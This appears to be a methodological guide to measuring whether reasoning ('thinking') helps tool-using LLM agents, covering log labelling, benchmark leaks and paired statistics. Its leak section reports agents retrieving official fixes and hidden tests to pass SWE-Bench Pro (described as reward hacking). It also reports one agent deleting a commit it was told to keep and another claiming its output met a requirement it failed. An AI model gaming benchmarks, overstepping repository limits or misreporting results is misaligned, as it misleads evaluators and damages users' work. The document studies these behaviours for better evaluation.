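| Accuracy without a call, a0 (invented) | 0.50 | 0.70 |
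| Overall accuracy | 0.9032 | 0.7336 |

Thinking on scores 0.170 lower, even though its answers without a tool are better. To divide the gap, the evaluator can ask how much accuracy would change if only the call rate changed. The answer depends on which run's accuracies stay fixed. With the accuracies from thinking off, the drop in calls costs 0.72 × 0.48 = 0.346. With those from thinking on, it costs 0.72 × 0.28 = 0.202. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski take the average of the two, which is called an equal split or Shapley rule. They use it to compare each wording with all five combined, but it works equally well for two thinking settings:

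part from the call rate = ½ × (0.12 − 0.84) × (0.28 + 0.48) = −0.274

The rest of the gap is −0.170 + 0.274 = +0.104. In this example, calling tools less often accounts for a loss of 27.4 points, and better answers within the two groups account for a gain of 10.4.

These numbers are an accounting breakdown, not causal effects, because the groups can contain different questions under each setting. Sorting attempts by call count fails for the same reason. Suppose there are 100 questions. The non-thinking model answers 16 without a tool and gets 8 right. The thinking model answers 88 without a tool, including those same 16, and gets about 62 right. If thinking had no effect on the model's ability to answer without a tool, it would still get 8 of the original 16 right, and the other 72 would be easier questions, on which it is right about 74% of the time. The apparent gain of 10.4 points from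 better answers would then come entirely from a different mix of questions.

For the same reason, a1 − a0 does not measure the benefit of making a call. In *Screenshots or Tools?*, the reasoning model's attempts at word-processing tasks succeeded far less often when it called a tool, partly because it called tools on harder tasks and partly because it gave the tools the wrong parameters. An evaluator who put those accuracies into the formula might conclude that the agent should stop using tools, which could make it worse on the tasks where it needs them.

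The split is still a useful first look, especially when one call settles the question. In Modrzejewski and Radzikowski's tests, changes in call rates accounted for 94% of the variation in the performance gaps between models across different wordings of the molecule questions, 75% for graphs and 57% for music, but less than 10% for tables and mathematics. When the researchers made half of the molecule reports wrong, the models called as often as before, but differences in call rates no longer explained much of the variation. The formula also doesn't help when an agent calls a tool on every task, because the call rate is then 100% in both runs, however many calls the agent makes.

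### Exchanging recorded search results

A more expensive control swaps the search results between the agent with thinking on and the agent with thinking off. The evaluator records the results from both runs, puts each set into a new conversation with the other thinking setting, and asks for an answer with no further searches. This can provide the two accuracies that ordinary runs don't measure, and with them estimates of the direct and indirect effects of thinking. The evaluator should also test each setting with its own recorded results, because an agent that can't search again may do worse even with the information it found itself.

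Bellam's experiments show how much the ability to use information can vary with model size. Before an agent's first turn, Bellam inserted a search result with ten lines of code. In one version, some of the lines showed the functions the agent had to find, and in another they were all distractors. Showing the right functions raised accuracy by 6.9 points for Qwen3-1.7B, 16.4 for the 4B model and 21.4 for the 32B model. The largest model gained the most even though it was already the best at finding the code by itself. These runs all had thinking off, but thinking might similarly help a model recognise the right line, and exchanging results would reveal this.

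Bellam also did the reverse, replacing every line in the extra tools' output that showed one of the right functions with random code. For Qwen3-4B, this removed about 76% of the gain from the extra tools. This kind of masking is a good way to check whether the information an evaluator cares about is what helped.

The recorded conversations need careful editing because the non-thinking agent can benefit from any of the thinking agent's reasoning left in them. Removing the reasoning but keeping the calls is better, although a long query or a commented script may still reveal some of the reasoning. Removing the calls as well leaves the results without an explanation of why they were requested, and Guo and colleagues' tests suggest that some agents would do worse without that context.

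Even after good editing, a thinking agent might see a contradiction in the other agent's results and be unable to check it, because the control doesn't allow another search. The control therefore measures how well the agent uses a fixed set of documents when thinking, and leaves out any benefit from knowing what to look up next.

A simpler version can show what later searches add. *When Your Agent Opens the Chat App* (2026) describes an agent that answers questions by searching old conversations. In one control, the agent wrote its own first query but could not search again after seeing the results. Running this control with thinking on and off would show whether thinking helps with the first query. Comparing these runs with unrestricted ones would show how much the agent gains in each setting from being able to search again.

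### Instructions or budgets assigned at random

The remaining approach changes how often the agent calls its tools without touching the thinking setting. The evaluator randomly gives some attempts an instruction such as "tool calls are expensive, so use them sparingly" and leaves it out of the others. Random assignment makes the two groups of tasks comparable, so a difference in accuracy is an effect of the instruction. If the instruction affects accuracy only by changing the number of calls, the evaluator can go further and estimate what those calls were worth:

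value of a call = (change in accuracy) ÷ (change in calls per task)

Statisticians call the instruction an instrumental variable. Repeating the experiment with thinking on and off shows whether tool calls help less when the model thinks. If removing one call per task lowers the score by 20 points with thinking off and 5 with it on, thinking is probably replacing much of the information from the tools.

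*LLM Agents Already Know When to Call Tools* shows how strongly different instructions affect the number of tool calls. Each of six models attempted every task under each of five instructions, which serves the same purpose as random assignment. These are the total calls Qwen3-32B made on 2,250 tasks.

| Instruction about tools | Calls |
|---|---|
| Tool use is mandatory | 2,559 |
| No explicit requirement | 2,404 |
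| Only if necessary | 2,394 |
| Expensive, use sparingly | 1,912 |
| Do not use any tools | 451 |

The instruction "only if necessary" reduced the number of calls by only ten. Dividing a change in accuracy by so small a change in calls would give a meaningless number, so the evaluator needs a pilot to find an instruction that changes the number of calls enough both with thinking on and with it off.

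The value of a call also depends on which calls the instruction removes. Averaged over the six models, the "use sparingly" instruction removed 0.55 calls per easy task and lowered accuracy by 6.3 points, or about 11 points per call. On hard tasks, it removed only 0.35 calls but lowered accuracy by 11.1 points, or about 32 points per call. Neither figure applies to calls the agent would make regardless of the instruction.

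Small changes in wording can have much larger effects than an explicit request to save calls. Gong, Han and colleagues (2026), in *How Do Agentic LLMs Decide to Call Tools?*, tested Qwen3-8B with thinking off on coding requests that differed only in their verb. The average probability that it would begin with a tool call was 85% with neutral wording and 0.4% with verbs such as "discuss" or "explore". In Modrzejewski and Radzikowski's tests, the older Qwen2.5-72B called a tool in at most 3% of attempts when asked to reply with only the letter of the answer, but in at least 61% under the other wordings. The same request had much less effect on some other models.

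Most of these wordings change more than the number of calls. A model that "discusses" a function instead of writing it has done a different task. A request for only the letter may also discourage the model from writing out its reasoning. Adding "think step by step" can have the opposite effect. It is a standard way to get a model to reason when its thinking is off, and *Thinking Inertia* (2026) uses it for that purpose. The formula for the value of a call is wrong in all these cases because the instruction also affects accuracy in ways that don't involve the tools.

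Asking a model to reason about whether it needs a tool can stop it from making valid tool calls. In *LLM Agents Already Know When to Call Tools*, this instruction reduced Llama 3.3 70B's calls from more than 4,000 to zero, and its accuracy fell from 83.1% to 47.9%. The model described the calls it would make but never wrote one in a valid format.

Randomly assigned budgets avoid most of these problems because they don't change the prompt. The harness might stop some attempts after three calls and others after ten, without warning the agent, then ask for a final answer. The agent can't change its behaviour in advance, so any difference in accuracy comes from the calls it didn't get to make and the reasoning that would have followed them. But a cap always removes the last calls, which the agent may be using to check an answer it already has.

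## Reading the logs to see what the calls did

Reading the logs from the main comparison takes less effort than most control experiments, and it can show what individual calls contributed, which a count can't. Guo and colleagues describe an agent that was asked what a glove in a photograph was made of. Before answering, it wrote a Python script that reloaded the same photograph without cropping or enlarging it. The call succeeded but gave the agent no new information. A model without tools got the question right on its first try.

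Many of the tool calls made by two image agents, DeepEyesV2 and Thyme, were unnecessary. Each agent was run with its tools and again with a prompt that forbade them, and a separate model was trained without ever seeing a tool call. At least one of the two tool-free alternatives solved 93.2% of the problems that DeepEyesV2 solved with tools, and 96.0% of those that Thyme did. The overlap would look smaller with only one tool-free run. The tools also seem to have hurt DeepEyesV2 about as often as they helped it. On problems where it called a tool, it was right only with tools 9.3% of the time and right only without them 9.4% of the time.

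These agents had the image from the start, so their tools could add little. A search agent that needs today's exchange rate, however, doesn't have it until a tool call returns it.

### Choosing which logs to read

Two runs of 200 tasks produce 400 logs, which is a lot to read closely. The best place to start is with the tasks the agent solved in only one setting, because the whole difference in accuracy comes from them. If the agent solves 24 tasks only with thinking on and 16 only with it off, those 40 tasks produce the four-point gap, and the evaluator should read both logs for each. Some of these disagreements will be due to chance, so the logs can suggest explanations but not prove them.

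Li, Oh and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking Makes LLM Agents Introverted*, used this approach on simulated customer service and phone tasks. They picked tasks where an agent failed with thinking and succeeded without it, and traced each failure back through the conversation. Their "thinking" was a compulsory reasoning step added through a tool or a prompt. The thinking agents told users less about what they had found, such as which flights were available, so some users made the wrong choice. Someone who labelled only the tool calls would have missed this, because an agent can make the right call and not tell the user the result.

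Those cases all came from one side of the disagreement, so they couldn't show whether the fault was specific to thinking. Li and colleagues therefore also counted how often agents gave users information across the customer service tasks. Nearly all seven models did this less often with thinking on.

The evaluator also needs to read logs from some tasks that had the same result under both settings. Suppose repeated searches appear in 12 of the 16 attempts that failed only with thinking on, and in 17 of the thinking attempts at 22 tasks that both settings solved. Repeated searches are then about as common in the successes as in the failures, which gives little reason to think they caused the failures. If both settings solved 110 tasks in total, the evaluator counts each of the 22 five times when estimating rates for the whole benchmark. Otherwise, the tasks with different results would have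 too much influence.

Tasks that both settings fail can reveal faults in the benchmark. OpenAI audited SWE-Bench Pro partly by reviewing model attempts and records of failures to find tasks that were probably flawed.

### Six labels

A short set of labels is enough for most comparisons. The examples here use the question about how many days passed between the openings of two bridges.

| Label | When to use it | Example |
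|---|---|---|
| Supplied needed information | The result was correct and new, and the agent used it | A search returns 19 March 1932 |
| Checked an answer | The agent already had an answer and the call tested it | Python repeats a subtraction the model did in its text |
| Repeated earlier work | The call could only return what the agent already had | The agent runs the same Golden Gate search again |
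| Misled the agent | The agent relied on a wrong or irrelevant result | A page gives the wrong year and the agent uses it |
| Retrieved a leaked answer | The result contained the benchmark's own answer | A page lists the question with its answer, 1,895 days |
| Needed call missing | The agent lacked information that a tool could have supplied | The agent misremembers a date and never searches |

The label "needed call missing" applies to a whole attempt, and the other labels apply to single calls. A call that fits no other label, such as a search with no results, can go under "no effect".

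It is hard to know whether the agent needed the information it used. Guo and colleagues had a language model label the trajectories and checked 40% of the labels by hand. In some trajectories, a tool had supplied new, correct information that the agent used. Without tools, DeepEyesV2 had still solved 59.7% of the problems in its trajectories of this kind, and Thyme had solved 79.4%. If the evaluator has also run both settings without tools, those runs can help show whether the agent needed the information.

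The reader has to know what a task requires to find missing calls. *CCTU* (Ye, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of tool use under strict rules, lists the tools each question requires and the results they should return, so a program could find the missing calls. For other benchmarks, the reader can write down the facts each task requires before opening any logs.

### Hiding the setting and the result

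A reader who knows that an attempt failed will look for a bad call and probably find one. A reader who expects thinking to help may judge the same search careful when thinking was on and aimless when it was off. Before anyone labels the logs, the evaluator should therefore shuffle them and remove the thinking setting, the reasoning and the score. The evaluator should also hide the final answer until the reader has labelled the calls, because it often reveals whether the attempt succeeded.

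Readers may still be able to tell whether thinking was on from the number of calls or the amount of text around them. Asking them to guess after each log shows how well the blinding worked. Removing the reasoning also makes some labels harder to apply, since a test command could be a check on the agent's work or a first look at the problem. Readers can relabel a few logs with the reasoning restored to see whether the results change.

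A second reader should label some of the same logs independently. The percentage of labels on which two readers agree can be misleading when a label is rare. Suppose each reader finds a leaked answer in 10 of 100 logs, but they agree on only five of them. They still agree on 90 logs, because both found nothing in 85. Cohen's kappa corrects for the agreement that would occur by chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

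Chance agreement is 0.1 × 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.82, so kappa is (0.90 − 0.82) ÷ 0.18 = 0.44. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means agreement no better than chance, so these readers need a clearer definition of a leak.

*How to Interpret Agent Behavior* (Gao, Sun and colleagues, 2026) offers a much more detailed set of labels, with 10 broad actions, 46 narrower ones and 120 categories below those. When two of the researchers labelled 20 new sentences, their agreement (kappa) was 0.87 for the broad actions and 0.72 for the narrower ones. Agreement between a language model and one researcher was 0.74 and 0.71. The sentences came from research papers about agents, so agreement on long, messy logs could well be lower. The labels describe what an agent did, such as running a test, but not whether it helped.

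A language model can label far more logs than people can, but the evaluator has to check the model's errors separately for each thinking setting. If the model finds 95% of the repeated calls in short logs and only 80% in long ones, the setting with longer logs will look more efficient than it is.

The evaluator should report how many calls per attempt received each label, as well as the share of calls that did. Suppose an agent makes three calls with thinking on, two of which supply needed information, and eight calls with thinking off, three of which supply it. The agent chose its calls better with thinking on but obtained less of the needed information.

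### Leaked answers

An agent that searches more has more chances to find the benchmark's answers. SWE-Bench Pro takes its tasks from real software projects whose programmers have already solved the problems. In the original test environment, a project's history can include the commit (a saved set of changes) with the official fix. Sun and colleagues found that GPT-5.6-sol read this commit on 15.9% of their 44 tasks at low effort and 75.0% at xhigh, the highest level they tested.

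They then ran the same tasks with the history removed and network access restricted to approved sources of software packages.

| GPT-5.6-sol's reasoning effort | Solved, original environment | Solved, corrected environment |
|---|---|---|
| None | 65.9% | 43.2% |
| Low | 61.4% | 59.1% |
| Medium | 72.7% | 56.8% |
| High | 72.7% | 61.4% |
| Xhigh | 77.3% | 59.1% |

In the original environment, the model solved 27 tasks at low effort and 34 at xhigh. In the corrected one, it solved 26 at both, so the gain from higher effort disappeared. With one attempt at each of 44 tasks, a real gain or loss of several points is still possible.

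Other models' gains shrank less. In Sun and colleagues' results, the average improvement across all eight models from the lowest level with reasoning to the highest was 25.9 points in the original environment and 8.2 in the corrected one, about a third as much. Claude Sonnet 5 went from a gain of 25 points to a loss of about 7.

Leaks can also hide a benefit of thinking. GPT-5.6-sol's score rose by 11.4 points from no reasoning to xhigh in the original environment, and by 15.9 in the corrected one. Without reasoning, the model solved ten fewer tasks once the fixes were unavailable, a larger drop than at any other level. Chance may explain part of the drop, but the model had probably been finding fixes without reasoning too. An agent that makes more calls with thinking off may find more leaked answers, so leaks don't necessarily favour thinking.

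Counting every attempt with a leaked answer as a failure overcorrects by a wide margin. GPT-5.6-sol read the fix on 33 tasks at xhigh, so this rule would leave it with at most 11 successes, or 25%. In the corrected environment, it solved 59.1%. On one task, the agent worked out a solution at xhigh, then found the official fix, copied it over its own file and confirmed that the two files matched exactly. It also solved that task without reasoning and without looking at the fix, in 15 model calls instead of 27. The leak made the xhigh attempt longer but probably didn't change its result.

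Running both settings again with the leak closed is better, but still imperfect. At xhigh effort, GPT-5.6-sol still tried to look up answers online on 68.2% of tasks, compared with 9.1% at low effort, and these blocked attempts took up some of its time. Removing the history also removes information that a programmer might legitimately use.

Sun and colleagues based their corrections on Jain's *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains*, from Cursor, a company that makes a coding tool. Jain had a model read 731 logs from Claude Opus 4.8 at max effort on SWE-Bench Pro, without telling it which attempts had passed. The agent had found the official fix on the web in 57% of them and in the project's history in 9%. On a related benchmark with several programming languages, the gain from low to max effort fell from 11.7 points to 7.7 when Jain blocked both routes. About two-thirds of that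 gain remained, so no standard correction would work for every model and benchmark.

The logs also show that an agent can get the idea of looking for a fix by accident. In one case, an agent tried to reproduce a 2019 bug in a program called jq, but the installed copy was newer than the fix. The bug didn't appear, so the agent concluded that someone had already fixed it and went looking for the fix.

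Blocking every source is hard. The Center for AI Safety's *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro* describes hiding the project history and blocking five GitHub addresses, and warns that these measures may be incomplete. Jain found an agent that had obtained the official fix and hidden tests from a copy of the benchmark on another site. A list of allowed sites is therefore safer than a list of blocked ones.

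That approach is harder for agents that have to search the open web. In *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) ran Tongyi DeepResearch on six medical benchmarks. They distinguished three kinds of leak: search results that pointed to places where the benchmark might be, pages that contained the question, and pages that contained both the question and its answer. On MedMCQA, which uses questions from Indian medical entrance exams, the agent opened a page with the answer for nearly a quarter of the questions. It got over 90% of those right, compared with 87.3% overall.

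Search results that only pointed to a possible leak had no consistent effect on accuracy. Questions with such results had higher accuracy on four of the benchmarks and lower accuracy on the other two. An evaluator who flags every visit to an exam website will therefore find many "leaks" that didn't matter, and has to check whether the answer was on the page.

Even a confirmed leak may barely change the score. Gemini Deep Research opened pages with both the question and the answer for 60 of 100 medical exam questions, but it scored 99% with web search and 97% even without it. An evaluator comparing thinking settings should therefore report how often the agent found leaked answers in each setting and how much each score changed without them.

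### More checking without a different result

Sun and colleagues also used Gao and colleagues' labels to see whether agents checked their work more at higher effort. They had Claude Sonnet 5 label logs from 30 tasks on each of the two agent benchmarks, then counted plans to verify something, commands that carried out the verification, and comparisons between actual and expected results.

On the corrected version of SWE-Bench Pro, all eight models did more checking at the highest effort level than at the lowest level with reasoning, both on tasks they passed at both levels and on tasks they failed at both. On Terminal-Bench, Claude Sonnet 5's checking rose from an average of 6.6 to 12.3 on tasks it passed at both levels, and from 4.3 to 5.5 on tasks it failed at both.

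These results show that an agent can check its work much more without changing the outcome. They don't show that the checks are useless, because both groups contain only tasks with the same outcome at both levels, which excludes any task where extra checking turned a failure into a success. To find out whether checks help, the evaluator has to read the logs of tasks with different outcomes and note whether each check found an error and whether the agent then fixed it.

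On two of those tasks, the agent checked its work but didn't check what the benchmark would test. On a Terminal-Bench task about inserting DNA, GPT-5.6-sol at its highest effort reported that its output met a numerical requirement, but the output failed the benchmark's test of that requirement. The low-effort attempt passed. On another task, GLM-5.2 did more checking at max effort but also rewrote a project's history and deleted a commit it was supposed to keep. Its lower-effort attempt passed.

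### Reasoning in place of a call

Thinking can also make an agent act too little. Cuadron, Li and colleagues (2025), in *The Danger of Overthinking*, described coding agents that relied on their predictions when they could have acted and checked the result. Some kept planning without doing much. Others issued several dependent actions at once without waiting to see whether the first worked, or gave up because they expected to fail.

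Cuadron and colleagues had a language model score each log from 0 to 10 for this behaviour without telling it whether the attempt had succeeded. Models with higher average scores solved fewer problems, and reasoning models averaged 3.5 compared with 2.2 for the others. The link with failure is partly built in, because an agent that gives up early will usually fail. The scores also need more checking. Four experts scored 20 logs, and their scores had a rank correlation of 0.8 with the language model's. That figure appears to be based on the averages of four models and, if so, the two rankings differed by one swapped pair.

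More reasoning didn't make overthinking worse in OpenAI's o1, the one model tested at two effort levels. From low to high effort, its average overthinking score fell from 2.77 to 2.43, and the share of problems it solved rose from 21.0% to 29.1%. The way it called tools mattered more. When it used OpenAI's built-in format for tool calls at high effort, its score fell to 1.05 and it solved 47.7%. Some of what looked like a reasoning problem may therefore have come from the harness.

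Newer coding agents often do the opposite and make more calls when they think more, as GPT-5.6-sol did at higher effort. But some models still have the older problem. Qwen3-8B, for example, rarely called a tool on the molecule questions with thinking on.

*CCTU* has more recent cases of both kinds of failure. Its 200 questions come with rules such as a maximum number of calls or a required order. Ye and colleagues ran each of nine models three times with thinking on and three times with it off. For seven of the models, thinking raised the share of questions solved without breaking a rule. The share fell from 10.7% to 7.7% for Kimi K2.5 and from 15.5% to 14.8% for Claude Opus 4.6, though the drop for Opus is small enough to be chance.

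They traced these exceptions to overthinking. In one example, when a query failed with thinking off, Claude Opus 4.6 adjusted the query's parameters and found the answer. With thinking on, it changed several parameters at once on every attempt and never found a combination that worked. In another, Kimi K2.5 had to locate a clash between Israel and Palestine. With thinking off, it tried each of the two names in turn and succeeded, but with thinking on it guessed other places and found nothing. A reader can look for this pattern by counting the parameters that change after each failed call.

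The harness told Seed-2.0-Pro to call certain tools in parallel, but the model skipped one because it assumed in its reasoning that it had already called that tool. The log would have shown the mistake. With thinking on, the model still solved 14.8% of the questions without breaking a rule, compared with 10.0% with it off. A failure in one log can explain that attempt, but the evaluator has to count such failures under both settings before blaming thinking for a difference in accuracy.

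## Telling a real difference from run-to-run variation

An agent run twice with the same configuration will fail some tasks it solved the first time and solve others it failed, so some of the differences between a run with thinking on and a run with thinking off have nothing to do with thinking. A gap between the two settings is evidence of an effect only if run-to-run variation would rarely produce one as large.

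### Why identical runs differ

Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, measured this variation with coding agents on the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified. They combined three models with two harnesses and two settings of temperature, which controls how randomly a model picks its next token, and ran each combination ten times. Within each combination, the best and worst runs differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points. A typical combination's scores had a standard deviation of 1.5 points, so two runs of the same agent would differ by three points or more about one time in six.

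The runs differed even at a temperature of zero, where a model should always pick the most likely token. Rounding errors vary with the hardware and with how a server groups requests, and they occasionally change which token the model picks. In one example, two runs on a task from Django, a web framework, had the same first 93 tokens of reasoning. One then continued "Let me search for the Paginator class", searched a single file, inserted the new code in the wrong place and failed. The other continued "Let me check the Django source code", searched a whole directory, found the right place and succeeded. A small change early in an attempt can alter the first tool call, and every later call depends on what that one returned.

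Agents that search the web also vary because search engines reorder their results and pages change. The model can change too. In *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2025) report that the hosting company Together AI replaced DeepSeek R1 with a newer version under the same name. Alternating runs with thinking on and off makes such changes unlikely to favour one setting, and also evens out server slowdowns. Replaying saved search results helps too, but only when the agent repeats a saved query.

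The total can stay nearly the same between runs even when many individual results change. In *Calculation and rejection diverge in language models tested at known mechanical limits* (2026), Claude Opus 5 rejected 9 of 18 flawed items about mechanics in one run and 8 in a rerun with the same settings. It gave the same verdict on only 11 items, so it must have dropped four of its earlier rejections and added three new ones. Scores on a single task can also vary widely. On an expense-reimbursement task in *SaaS-Bench* (2026), a Qwen model scored 0.80 in one run and 0.10 in another.

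It is therefore worth running one of the two settings twice. If two non-thinking runs with identical settings disagree on 30 tasks, a similar number of disagreements between thinking on and thinking off could be run-to-run variation alone.

### Testing the difference task by task

Because both settings attempt the same tasks, the evaluator can compare them one task at a time. The invented 200-task comparison from the discussion of logs had these results:

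| | Solved with thinking off | Failed with thinking off |
|---|---|---|
| Solved with thinking on | 110 | 24 |
| Failed with thinking on | 16 | 50 |

The agent solved 134 tasks (67%) with thinking on and 126 (63%) with it off. Statisticians call the 40 tasks with different results discordant.

The exact McNemar test asks how often a fair coin would split the discordant tasks at least this unevenly. *MameLoshnLM* (2026), a paper on a Yiddish language model, describes the calculation. If one setting alone solves b tasks, the other alone solves c, and X is the number of heads in b + c coin tosses, then:

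p = 2 × P(X ≤ the smaller of b and c)

If b and c are equal, p is 1. For 24 and 16, p is 0.27. If thinking made no difference, a split at least this uneven would happen about a quarter of the time, so the four-point gap is weak evidence of an effect. Some software, such as the Python library *evalci* (2026), switches to an approximation at 25 discordant tasks, but the exact version is easy to compute for any number.

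A p-value doesn't show how large the effect might be, so the evaluator also needs a confidence interval. *Disentangling Linguistic Relatedness from Task Alignment in Cross-Lingual Transfer* (2026) gives a simple formula for n tasks:

difference = (b − c) ÷ n

standard error = √(b + c − (b − c)² ÷ n) ÷ n

95% interval = difference ± 1.96 × standard error

In the example, the formula gives a difference of 4 points plus or minus 6.2, or from −2.2 to 10.2, so thinking could hurt slightly or help by ten points. Ignoring the pairing and treating the runs as two separate sets of tasks would widen the margin to plus or minus 9.3 points. The formula is unreliable when there are few discordant tasks, and Newcombe's method for paired proportions is then a better choice.

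If each task has several attempts under each setting, the evaluator should use a bootstrap that resamples whole tasks. A program draws 200 tasks at random from the original 200, allowing repeats, and keeps all of each drawn task's attempts under both settings. It then calculates the difference in accuracy between the settings. After it has done this 10,000 times, the middle 95% of the differences form the 95% confidence interval.

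Resampling single attempts would make the result look much more certain than it is, because repeated attempts at one problem show how well the model does on that problem but give little information about how it would do on others. Sun and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 5 ten attempts at each of 30 AIME problems, and it got 79.7% right with thinking off. They resampled whole problems and got an interval of 68% to 90%, whereas treating the data as 300 independent attempts would give about 75% to 84%.

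### Tasks lost at higher effort

Sun and colleagues also found that models often failed at higher effort on tasks they had solved at lower effort. On Terminal-Bench, all eight models failed at the highest effort level on at least one task they had solved at the lowest. When GPT-5.6-sol went from high to extra-high effort, it failed eight tasks it had previously solved and solved five it had previously failed, so its total fell from 76 to 73 of 89.

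The two runs had different outcomes on 13 tasks, split eight to five, which gives an exact p-value of 0.58. The difference is −3.4 points, with an interval from about −11 to +5. Extra-high effort might have hurt or helped this agent, and one run at each level isn't enough to tell which.

Eight lost tasks can still be strong evidence if no tasks were gained. When Sun and colleagues removed the leaked fixes from SWE-Bench Pro, GPT-5.6-sol at extra-high effort again lost eight tasks but gained none (p = 0.008). GPT-5.6-terra and Inkling both had a net loss of five tasks, or 11.4 points, but Terra lost seven and gained two (p = 0.18), while Inkling lost five and gained none (p = 0.06). Neither the number of lost tasks nor the net change is enough to judge a result.

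Sun and colleagues ran each agent only once per task at each effort level, so they checked their finding against published results from another benchmark, DeepSWE, which has 113 long software tasks. Those results cover five of their eight models, with four attempts per task at each effort level. Sun and colleagues counted a task as lost only if the model failed all four attempts at the higher level. Every model still lost at least one task at each step up in effort. Between high and extra-high effort, Claude Sonnet 5 lost 12 tasks and gained 7, a difference that could easily be due to chance (p = 0.36).

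Chance can produce these losses even under the stricter rule. An agent with a 30% chance of solving a task on each attempt will fail four times in a row 24% of the time. Sun and colleagues concluded that the losses occurred "at rates comparable to chance" and described them as observed reversals instead of systematic decreases. But that conclusion appears only in a footnote, while in the abstract they write that higher effort "frequently fails on tasks that lower effort solved". A reader could easily think the extra effort caused the failures.

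Run-to-run variation also matters for the proposed remedy of starting at the lowest effort and retrying at the highest after a failure. On Terminal-Bench, this raised GPT-5.6-sol's success rate to 88.6%, compared with 83.0% for a single attempt at the highest effort. But any second attempt gives an agent another chance, so a fair comparison gives both sides the same number of attempts. On DeepSWE, the model solved 76.8% of tasks with a low-effort attempt followed by an extra-high one, and 79.9% with up to two extra-high attempts. The advantage of the mixed approach was its price, at $3.80 per task instead of $6.04.

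### How many tasks, and how many attempts at each

Before running anything, the evaluator can estimate how many tasks the comparison needs. Let d be the share of tasks likely to be discordant and δ the smallest difference worth detecting. For an 80% chance of finding that difference at the usual 5% significance level:

number of tasks ≈ (1.96 + 0.84)² × (d − δ²) ÷ δ²

If 20% of tasks are discordant and the true difference is 5 points, this is 7.84 × 0.1975 ÷ 0.0025, or about 620 tasks.

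| Discordant tasks | To detect 3 points | To detect 5 points | To detect 10 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15% | 1,300 | 460 | 110 |
| 20% | 1,700 | 620 | 150 |
| 30% | 2,600 | 930 | 230 |

Many agent benchmarks are much smaller than this. Terminal-Bench, for example, has 89 tasks. If about 15% of them are discordant, as with GPT-5.6-sol, a comparison has an 80% chance of detecting a difference only if the difference is around 11 points or more. A pilot gives a rough value for d, and running the same configuration twice shows how much of d comes from chance.

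Given a fixed number of attempts, it is usually better to spread them over many tasks than to repeat a few. Thinking helps more on some tasks than on others, and repeating a task doesn't reduce the uncertainty about tasks that the evaluator never tried. Let B be the variance of thinking's true effect from task to task, and W the variance that chance adds to one pair of attempts, one with thinking on and one with it off. With n tasks and k pairs per task:

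standard error = √((B + W ÷ k) ÷ n)

Suppose B is 0.05 and W is 0.15, and the evaluator can afford 600 pairs of attempts.

| Tasks | Pairs of attempts per task | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| 600 | 1 | 1.8 points |
| 100 | 6 | 2.7 points |
| 20 | 30 | 5.2 points |

With 20 tasks, even unlimited repeats would leave an error of 5 points. Repeats make sense when there are no more tasks to add. On a benchmark of 100 tasks, going from one pair of runs per task to six would reduce the error from 4.5 points to 2.7. Repeats are also the only way to measure consistency. One of Bjarnason and colleagues' agents solved 34.4% of tasks on an average attempt. Over five attempts, it solved 52.9% at least once but only 15.5% every time, so more than a third of the tasks had mixed results.

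The relative sizes of B and W depend on the agent and the tasks. *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations* (2025) describes repeated runs on two question-answering benchmarks, GAIA and FRAMES, in which stability varied considerably with the model and the difficulty of the questions. It recommends reporting the intraclass correlation, the share of the variation in results that comes from differences between tasks rather than between attempts at the same task.

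Published advice about how many runs to do can apply more narrowly than it seems to. Bjarnason and colleagues calculate that detecting a 2-point improvement takes about nine runs of each agent, and a 1-point improvement about 36. These figures treat the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified as fixed, so they are right for deciding which agent is better on that benchmark, but they leave out the uncertainty about how either agent would do on other software problems. *Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026) reports 52 runs of each combination of agent and model on a single task, which gives a detailed picture of the variation on that task but almost no information about any other.

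### The Holistic Agent Leaderboard

The best-known evidence that more reasoning can hurt agents comes from Kapoor and colleagues, who ran 21,730 attempts with nine models on nine benchmarks covering coding, web browsing, scientific work and customer service. They also compared Claude Opus 4.1, Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet with no reasoning and with high reasoning, and OpenAI's o4-mini at low and high effort. Accuracy was equal or lower at the higher level in 21 of the 36 comparisons across benchmarks and harnesses.

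In the abstract, Kapoor and colleagues describe this as "higher reasoning effort reducing accuracy in the majority of runs". That would be true only if at most two of the 21 were ties. At least one was a tie, since Claude Opus 4.1 solved 54% of 50 software problems both with and without reasoning in a harness called SWE-Agent. Ties are common on benchmarks this small, where one task changes the score by two percentage points.

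Even if all 21 were decreases, the evidence would be weak, because 36 fair coin flips would split 21 to 15 or more unevenly about 40% of the time. That calculation also assumes the comparisons are independent, which they aren't, since they involve only four models and some use the same tasks in two harnesses. A single model that handles long reasoning badly could account for several of the decreases. The result does count against the idea that more reasoning reliably helps, because if it did, far more than 15 of the comparisons should have shown a gain.

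The effect of reasoning on a single model could also change direction between harnesses. On CORE-Bench Hard, which asks agents to reproduce published research, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's score fell from 36% to 24% with high reasoning in one harness and rose from 31% to 38% in another. The harness may have changed the effect of reasoning, or one or both changes may be due to chance. Kapoor and colleagues ran most evaluations only once because of the cost, so we can't tell from their results which explanation is right.

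"High" also meant less reasoning than it does today. For Anthropic's models it was a budget of 4,096 reasoning tokens, and OpenAI doesn't disclose what its levels allow. The finding applies to modest amounts of reasoning in models from 2025. Most of the newer models that Sun and colleagues tested did better on Terminal-Bench at their highest level than at their lowest level with reasoning, although the gap was small for some.

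The leaderboard's plots of accuracy against cost are more useful for choosing a setting. For each benchmark, they mark the Pareto frontier, the configurations that give the best accuracy for the money. The most expensive run was on the frontier in only one of the nine benchmarks. Claude Opus 4.1 was on the frontier for one benchmark when accuracy was plotted against dollars and for three when it was plotted against tokens. Because most points come from single runs, a configuration just below the frontier may be as good as one on it.

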